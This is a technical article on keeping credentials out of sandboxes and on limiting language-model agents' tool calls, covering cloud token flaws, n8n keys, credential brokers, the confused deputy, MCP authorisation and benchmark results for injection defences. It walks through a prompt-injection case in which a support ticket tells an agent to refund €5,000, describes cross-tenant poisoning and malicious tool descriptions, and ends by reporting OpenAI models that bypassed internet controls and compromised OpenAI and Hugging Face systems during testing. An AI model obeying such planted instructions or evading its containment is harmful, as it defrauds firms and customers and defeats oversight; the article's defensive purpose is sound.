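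Instead of storing a secret, a machine in the cloud can request temporary credentials from the provider's metadata service, at an address that only that machine can reach. The operator decides in advance what those credentials permit. Code that can reach the service can usually get them too, so the sandbox's network rules have to cover this internal address as well as the internet.

Temporary credentials can still be dangerous if they permit too much. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports two flaws in an AWS helper for installing packages. An attacker who could influence a package's name could run commands in the code interpreter and read its temporary credentials. The attack required a vulnerable version of the helper and an interpreter that the customer had given AWS permissions. BeyondTrust, which found the flaws, said that the Firecracker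 boundary around the interpreter held. The possible damage therefore depended on what the credentials allowed. AWS fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1. BeyondTrust recommends giving the interpreter no credentials if its code doesn't need AWS.

### When a sandbox could get its neighbours' tokens

Azure Automation, a Microsoft service that runs customers' scheduled scripts, shows what can go wrong when customers share a source of tokens. A customer's script can obtain a token for a managed identity, an account that Azure maintains so the customer doesn't have to store a password. The customer chooses which resources the identity may use.

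iTnews' *Azure 'AutoWarp' bug allowed unauthorised account access* explains that Azure customers' jobs ran in separate sandboxes but could share a virtual machine. Tsarimi, of the security company Orca Security, found and named AutoWarp, a flaw that let code in one sandbox contact the internal server that managed other customers' sandboxes and get those customers' tokens. An attacker might have gained full control of a customer's resources and data, depending on the permissions the customer had given its identity.

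Orca reported the Azure Automation flaw to Microsoft on 6 December 2021. Microsoft's *Disclosure of Vulnerability in Azure Automation Managed Identity Tokens* (2022) states that the company fixed it four days later by blocking access to each token from every sandbox except the one entitled to it. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had misused the tokens. Orca published the details on 7 March 2022, according to MSSP Alert's *Microsoft Azure Cloud Vulnerability Mitigated*.

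The attack required only requests to an internal address, so a stronger kernel boundary between the sandboxes might not have helped. A service that issues tokens has to check which sandbox sent each request, because any code on the same machine may be able to reach it.

### One key for every credential in n8n

In n8n, a Code node can update a database by passing its result to a database node. The n8n process handles the login, so the Code node doesn't need the password. This protects the password only while that process remains secure.

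n8n lets administrators divide credentials among projects, but Compass Security points out that the encryption key belongs to the whole instance. An attacker who takes over a single queue-mode worker can therefore decrypt the payroll credential even if that worker has only ever handled marketing workflows.

GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed secrets, notes that a default n8n installation keeps its database, which holds the encrypted credentials, as a file in the same folder as the key. An attacker who can read that folder can copy both and decrypt every stored credential on another computer, which n8n would not detect. Pillar Security's researchers could also read the key and decrypt every stored credential after they escaped from the expression filter.

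GitGuardian also found operators who had chosen poor encryption keys. Of 31,793 n8n instances it identified on the internet, 4,398 exposed an identifier derived from the key. In 129 cases, the identifier matched a key already published on GitHub. Encryption would give those operators little protection if an attacker copied only their database. n8n generates a random key by default, so this problem affects operators who replace it with a weaker one.

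By default, n8n also derived the secret that signs login tokens from the same key, so an attacker with the key could log in as certain users. GitGuardian recommends setting a separate random secret for signing tokens. n8n said it planned to address the problem, but GitGuardian had not confirmed all the fixes when it published its findings in August 2026.

n8n's *Use external secret stores* describes how organisations on the Enterprise plan can keep secrets in an outside vault. But n8n stores its vault connection details in the same database, encrypted under the same instance key, so an attacker with n8n's access can retrieve any secret the connection can read. The vault still helps if the operator limits the connection to a few secrets. It also lets the operator cut off n8n's access in one place.

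To limit what one stolen key can decrypt, GitGuardian recommends a separate instance for each team or application, and n8n advises operators never to share a key between test and production systems.

### One payroll query, three ways to authenticate

Suppose a workflow author at the example firm writes code to add up the 12-member sales team's pay for November. The firm's payroll service has a web interface, and the workflow's account can read all 200 employees' records and change their bank details. The firm could let the code authenticate in any of three ways.

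The workflow can pass the account's password to the code, which then logs in. This works with almost any service and takes the least effort.

**Issuing a short-lived token.** A trusted program outside the sandbox holds the password. For each run, it obtains a token that permits reading only those 12 records for the next five minutes, and gives the code the token but not the password. This requires a payroll service that can issue such narrow tokens. If its tokens expire quickly but carry all the account's permissions, the code could probably still copy every record and change some bank details within five minutes.

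Sandboxed code can send its request without a password to a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox. The broker checks the request, adds the password and forwards the request to its destination, such as a payroll service. The code gets only the response. Vercel's firewall can do this by adding a secret to requests for a particular destination.

The table shows what a hostile author would gain. An outsider with the author's stolen password would gain the same.

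| Method | Gain during the run | Gain after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Password in the sandbox | All 200 records and the power to change bank details | The same, until the firm changes the password |
| Five-minute token for 12 records | Those 12 records | The same records until the token expires |
| Broker that permits only the sales query | Those 12 records | None |
| Broker that permits any request to the payroll service | All 200 records and the power to change bank details | None |

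The "after" column assumes that the attacker can reach the payroll service from somewhere else and can't start the workflow again. An attacker who can rerun the workflow could get a new token or send more requests through the broker. In every case, the attacker keeps any copied records they can get out of the sandbox.

The last two rows differ only in the broker's rules. A broker prevents the code from stealing the password, but hostile code can still make every request the broker permits. Even a rule that allows reading one employee's record at a time is too broad, because a short loop could request all 200. The firm should permit only the exact query and limit how often the code may send it.

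The broker and the token can also be combined. Tuttle suggests that an operator's proxy could exchange the sandbox's identity for a narrow credential. Vercel identifies the sandbox behind each request with a signed token, so the proxy can apply different rules to different sandboxes. An attacker who tricked the proxy into sending the narrow credential to the wrong place would then get only the 12 records, not the whole payroll.

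### When a broker releases the secret

A broker has to bind each secret to its proper destination. Docker Sandboxes runs agents in microVMs and keeps their keys in a proxy on the host. However, PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that the proxy could send keys to a new destination without the developer's approval if a third-party kit (a package that configures an agent) changed after the developer had approved it.

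The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected the keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. A researcher at Endor Labs demonstrated it with a test key, and there are no confirmed reports of widespread attacks. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The microVM's isolation again held, and the keys were still safer in the proxy than in the agent's environment variables, where any code could have read them without exploiting a flaw.

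Brokers also don't work with every protocol. Vercel's firewall can filter PostgreSQL connections by domain name, but it can't add a password to them. To keep a database password out of the sandbox, an operator could write a small service that runs a few fixed queries and returns the results.

An n8n database node is also a kind of broker, but it places few limits on queries. The workflow's author writes the query, and n8n runs it with whatever permissions the stored account has. The firm therefore has to restrict the account's permissions in the database itself.

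### Network rules and credentials for the example firm

The support agent's script needs only its copy of the two invoices, so the firm should block all of the sandbox's network traffic, including DNS lookups and requests to any metadata service. Before copying the invoices in, the agent's program should check that they belong to the customer who is asking. Hostile code could then send data out only through its output, and the invoices in the sandbox would be ones the customer is already allowed to see.

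On the n8n server, the runner's container should be able to contact only n8n. An author can still send data out through a web-request node, which runs in the n8n process, or through the SSH node, so the firm also needs egress rules for the server itself. With forty authors, the list of permitted services will be long, and some of those services will accept uploads.

The second instance, for payroll, can have a much shorter allowlist, perhaps only the payroll service and the firm's mail server. The instance should have its own encryption key and two payroll accounts, one that can only read records and one that can change them. Most payroll workflows would use the read-only account. A workflow that changes bank details needs the account with write access, and a hostile author of that workflow could redirect somebody's salary with a request that every network rule permits. The firm could have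 the payroll service hold each change to bank details until a second person confirms it.

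## Tool calls by language-model agents

A credential broker can limit which requests reach a service, but it can't identify whose instructions led to them. This matters for an agent because text in a web page, an email or a support ticket can influence which tools its model calls.

Suppose an employee on the example firm's support team asks the agent to answer a customer's ticket about two invoices. The ticket also contains an instruction for the agent to refund €5,000 to a certain bank account. If the model follows this instruction, the agent's program sends the refund service an ordinary request. Every identity check passes because the employee has logged in properly and the firm installed the program, even though nobody at the firm asked for a refund.

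### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

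The compiler had permission to change that file, although the customer did not. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for each file. A program in this position, which uses its own authority for a purpose that somebody else has chosen, is called a confused deputy.

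The parts of Hardy's story correspond to those of the support agent:

| At Tymshare | At the example firm |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The customer who ran the compiler | The employee who asked for an answer to the ticket |
| The file name that the customer typed | The attacker's text in the ticket |
| The compiler's permission to write in the system directory | The agent's permission to issue refunds |
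| The billing records | The firm's money |

At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler also supplied the harmful file name. The support employee did nothing wrong, so a stricter login for employees would not help.

Hardy pointed out that the code for writing debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. An agent can become dangerous in the same way. If it can only read tickets and draft replies for staff to check, a hostile ticket can't do much. Once somebody adds a refund tool, every ticket can lead to a payment.

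Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass in another for the debugging output. A customer who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability to pass in for that file. Similarly, the firm could give its agent references to the two invoices instead of letting it request any invoice by number.

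Capabilities probably help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler, because the compiler's code determined which file received which output, while an agent's model makes such choices. If the agent holds one capability for reading internal notes and another for writing to the customer, hostile text could cause it to copy the notes into the reply. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence things that should depend only on trusted input.

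### Whose authority a tool call should have

The firm could run the agent's tool calls under the agent's own service account, with the employee's full permissions, or with only the permissions that this task needs.

Suppose the service account can read all invoices and issue refunds of any size, because the agent works for the whole team. The employee can also read all invoices but can refund at most €500. To answer the ticket, the agent only needs to read the customer's two invoices and reply to the address on file. The table shows what happens if the model follows hostile instructions in the ticket.

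| Instruction in the ticket | Agent's service account | Employee's full permissions | Permissions for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund €5,000 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Refund €400 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Put another customer's invoices in the reply | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Tell the customer that they owe nothing | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A service account is the easiest option to set up. But it lets employees use the agent to exceed their own permissions, and the refund service may log only the agent's identity.

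Podala Narasimha suggests using the employee's permissions instead, by exchanging the employee's login token for a more limited one that names both the employee and the agent. Each tool then allows only what both may do. This stops the €5,000 refund, but an attacker can still misuse anything the employee is allowed to do. An administrator who asks an agent to summarise a web page would therefore take a much bigger risk than a trainee who asks for the same thing.

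If the agent answers customers without an employee involved, the customer is the requesting user. Customers can normally see only their own invoices, so giving the agent the customer's permissions would be almost as safe as choosing permissions for the task. The firm would first have to confirm who the customer is, and an email's sender address isn't enough to do that.

Limiting an agent's permissions to what the task needs gives the best protection, provided that hostile text in a ticket can't influence which permissions the agent gets. The agent's program should therefore choose the permissions before the model reads the ticket. For a question about invoices, the program can look up the customer's number in the ticket system and request access to that customer's invoices only. Choosing permissions is harder if the employee writes "sort out this customer's problem", because a refund might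 be the right answer. The program could then start with read access and ask the employee to approve any payment the agent later tries to make.

None of these rules prevents the agent from making a false statement in its reply, because the agent has to be allowed to write to the customer. The customer who planted the instruction could later present the reply as the firm's written agreement that they owe nothing.

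### What the Model Context Protocol requires of remote servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The agent's program acts as a client, and an MCP server offers tools such as an invoice lookup. The current specification is dated 28 July 2026, as WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, confirmed in September.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Remote servers that support it should follow rules based on OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access without telling it their password. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, connecting the support agent to an invoice server works roughly like this:

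1. The invoice server tells the agent's program which authorisation server issues its tokens. It should also say which scopes, or named permissions, the program needs.
2. The program asks that authorisation server for access and must name the invoice server as the place where it will use the token.
3. The employee approves the request, and the program receives a code that it can exchange for a token. It must first check that the code came from the authorisation server it contacted, if that server identifies itself in its reply.
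4. The program sends the token with every request. The invoice server must reject any token that was issued for a different server.
5. If the invoice server calls another service, it must use a separate token for that service.

The check in step 4 prevents a dishonest MCP server that receives an agent's token from using it at the invoice server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also covers a confused deputy problem that can arise when an MCP server passes requests to an outside service under one fixed identity for all its clients. An attacker with a stolen authorisation code could exploit this to get a token without the user's consent. Such a server must therefore ask the user to approve each newly registered client.

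The rules on scopes are weaker. Clients should request only the scopes they need, but a client that gets no guidance in step 1 requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only basic permissions. If the server's developer includes every scope, the agent may end up with a token almost as powerful as a service account.

A valid token shows that the employee approved the agent's access to the invoice server, but not that the employee wanted a particular call. A server that follows every rule will therefore still carry out a hostile instruction if the token permits it.

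According to Model Context Protocol (2026), each request since the July revision carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block calls to certain tools without reading the rest of the request. The arguments are still in the body, so a gateway that checks only the name can't distinguish a €50 refund from a €5,000 one.

The revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, can give the model an identifier to send back later. Hostile text might cause the model to reveal that identifier. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers from accepting an identifier as proof of who is calling, and recommends tying each identifier to a user.

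OAuth doesn't protect the agent from a malicious tool description. The model reads tool descriptions to decide which tool to call, so a server's owner can put instructions in them, perhaps months after a firm approved the server. Podala Narasimha recommends a gateway that stores a fingerprint of each approved description and blocks the server if the description changes.

### Servers started as local processes

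An agent's program can also start an MCP server on its own machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, an arrangement called stdio in MCP. Under the MCP specification, these servers should get their credentials from the environment rather than follow the OAuth rules.

OAuth would add little protection against a local server, which usually runs under the same user ID as the agent's program and can therefore read the user's files without a token. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* acknowledges that a malicious local server can already run arbitrary code, and warns that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox", which leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

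Clients that let users install a local server with one click must show the complete command and get the user's approval before running it. Running it in a sandbox with few permissions is recommended but not required. The command may only name a package to download, so a user can approve it without learning anything about the code in the package.

A developer can run a local server in a container or in one of the sandboxes that coding agents use for shell commands, and give the server only the credentials it needs. The example firm could avoid the problem by running its invoice server on another machine. The agent's program would then need a token, and the invoice server couldn't read the program's files.

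### A check that ran the model's code

Controls on tool calls don't help if a program executes the model's output somewhere else. GitHub's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* (2026) describes such a flaw, CVE-2026-33873. Langflow's assistant writes new components from a user's description. To validate the code before returning it, Langflow executed it and created an object from the resulting component. Anyone who could use the assistant and influence the model's answer could therefore run Python with the server's privileges.

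This is the same design error as in CVE-2025-3248, Langflow's earlier code-checking flaw, except that here a model wrote the code. A safe check would parse the code and examine its structure without running it.

GitHub rates the flaw critical but notes that the danger depends on the installation. A developer working alone on a laptop may endanger only that laptop. On a shared server, most attackers with an account could already run Python, so the flaw added little to what they could do. The risk to honest users may have been greater. If somebody pasted a description from a website into the assistant, malicious text in it could have influenced the generated code, and Langflow might have run that code before the user could read it.

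The flaw affected versions up to 1.8.1, and Langflow fixed it in 1.9.0. GitHub's advisory recommends removing all code execution from the check. If a product has to run generated code, the advisory recommends asking for explicit approval and running the code in a sandbox separate from the main server.

### Rules for each tool call

A sandbox can't stop a refund that the agent requests through a legitimate tool. To stop one, the agent's program needs to check the model's request before calling the tool.

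Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out ordinary tasks while some of the data they read contains an attacker's instructions. Researchers count how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that turns an organisation's written policy into checks on each tool call, and compares it with AgentDojo's built-in defences.

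| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text for the model ("spotlighting") | 36.5% | Almost unchanged |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | Almost unchanged |
| Choosing the tools for each task in advance | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| *NOMOS*'s checks on each call | None | About 70.9% |

Spotlighting and repeating the request don't restrict which tools the agent can use, so any injection the model still follows succeeds. Choosing tools in advance does restrict them, but often removes one that the task needs. *NOMOS* keeps the tools available and checks each call separately. It still lowered the task completion rate by 8.3 percentage points, so roughly one in ten of the tasks the undefended agent could do no longer worked.

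*Bounded Agents* (2026) used a harsher test, which assumed that the attacker controlled the model completely. The researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than relying on hostile text to persuade the model. Their limits on what the agent could do stopped about 97% of the 609 attacks. Four of the 18 that succeeded did so because the policy lacked a rule for a particular combination of tools. In a separate test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the limits lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points.

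These results suggest that checks outside the model work much better than warnings inside the prompt. They don't rule out an attacker getting past a policy, since AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and a real attacker would look for a harmful call that the policy permits. Attack success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the harmful call, even if the defence blocks it.

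*LivePI* (2026) describes a policy that can allow a tool call, block it, or send it to a person for review. The decision depends on the tool's arguments and on whether the session is tainted, meaning that the agent has read untrusted text. The example firm could use this policy to allow small refunds that an employee requests directly, but require a review once the agent has read a ticket.

Losing about eight tasks in a hundred to prevent unauthorised refunds seems reasonable for the firm, because an employee can finish a ticket that the agent can't. The loss would be harder to accept if the agent worked overnight with nobody available to take over.

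### Keeping instructions apart from data

A policy examines the call after the model has already read the hostile text. Another approach keeps that text away from the model that decides what to do. Podala Narasimha cites CaMeL, a design with a planner that can use tools and a reader that handles untrusted text. At the example firm, it might work like this:

1. The planner sees only the employee's request to explain the difference between two invoices in a ticket. It writes a plan to read the ticket, fetch the invoices, compare them and reply to the customer.
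2. The reader sees the ticket but has no tools. It returns two invoice numbers.
3. The program checks that these are valid numbers and that both invoices belong to the customer.
4. The program carries out the rest of the plan.

The hostile text can make the reader return the wrong invoice numbers, but it can't add a refund to a plan that doesn't contain one. The reply still needs care because a model has to read the invoices to write it, and they may contain text the customer supplied.

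This design works best when the employee's request says what to do. If the employee writes "do what the customer asks", the planner can't make a plan without learning what the ticket says.

Information-flow control is a more flexible version of the same idea. The system labels data by how trusted their source is, carries the labels along as the agent works, and blocks certain actions if untrusted data has influenced them. A provenance policy also checks where a call's data came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested both kinds with an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When repeating the user's request was the only defence, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks without an attack and 72.5% during one. Adding the provenance policy lowered both figures. Newer models might work better under the restrictions, so these results are only a rough guide to how much the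 policy would reduce task completion today.

### Asking a person first

The firm can require a person to approve risky calls. Podala Narasimha would show the approver the requester's identity, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The arguments deserve the most attention, because the model writes the reason and hostile text may have influenced what it wrote. The approval should expire and apply only to that exact call. Otherwise an attacker might get approval for a €50 refund and then change the amount.

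MCP's July revision lets a server pause a tool call and ask for confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. This protects the user only if the client shows the question to a person. If the client lets the model answer, hostile text that led the model to make the call can also lead it to confirm the call.

Approval also loses its value when it becomes routine. Suppose the support agent handles 150 tickets a day and makes three tool calls for each. An employee who had to approve every call would see 450 requests a day, which would take 75 minutes at ten seconds each. If the firm received one hostile ticket a month, the employee would approve more than 9,000 harmless calls for each harmful one, and would probably stop reading them. Podala Narasimha acknowledges this approval fatigue but gives no figures for how quickly it sets in.

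The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Podala Narasimha lets agents read data and propose changes without approval, since a person reviews the proposals anyway, but requires approval for direct changes to live systems. If the support agent needed approval only for refunds and issued five a day, an employee could check each refund against its ticket.

### A new sandbox for each user

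Rules for tool calls don't cover the scripts that the agent runs, which need a new sandbox for each user.

If the firm runs all customers' scripts in the same container to save time, a hostile customer can get the agent to run a script that alters a Python library there. When the next customer's script loads the library, it secretly saves a copy of that customer's invoices. The attacker then sends another ticket, with a script that prints the saved invoices. The attacker can read another customer's data this way even though the container has no network access and nobody has escaped from it.

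Deleting the container after each customer's session removes both the altered library and the saved invoices. The agent's notes can also carry injected text from one customer's session into another's. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends separate memory for each tenant, a record of each note's source, and a review before anything based on untrusted text goes into long-term memory.

A developer who is the only user of a coding agent has less reason to start each session in a fresh sandbox. But if the sandbox keeps text from a hostile web page, that text can affect later sessions.

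### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Agents can also misuse their access without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

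OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, which involved hacking, so the incident is weak evidence about how likely an ordinary support agent is to attack anyone. It does show that a capable model may look for weaknesses in its containment in pursuit of a task. An operator who relies on one barrier to the internet therefore needs to consider what the agent could reach if that barrier failed.

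CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment (the models behaved in ways the company did not intend) as much as a failure of security.

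OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes changes to security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The report is the company's own account of its mistakes and fixes, but OpenAI also worked with two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on an independent assessment of how the models behaved.

The example firm can't retrain its model, but it can watch for blocked tool calls. Podala Narasimha considers a sudden rise in them a strong sign that somebody is trying to inject instructions. The firm should send these alerts to a person who is allowed to shut the agent down, and practise the shutdown. Revoking the agent's credentials should stop its tool calls even if the program keeps running, as long as every tool checks the credentials.
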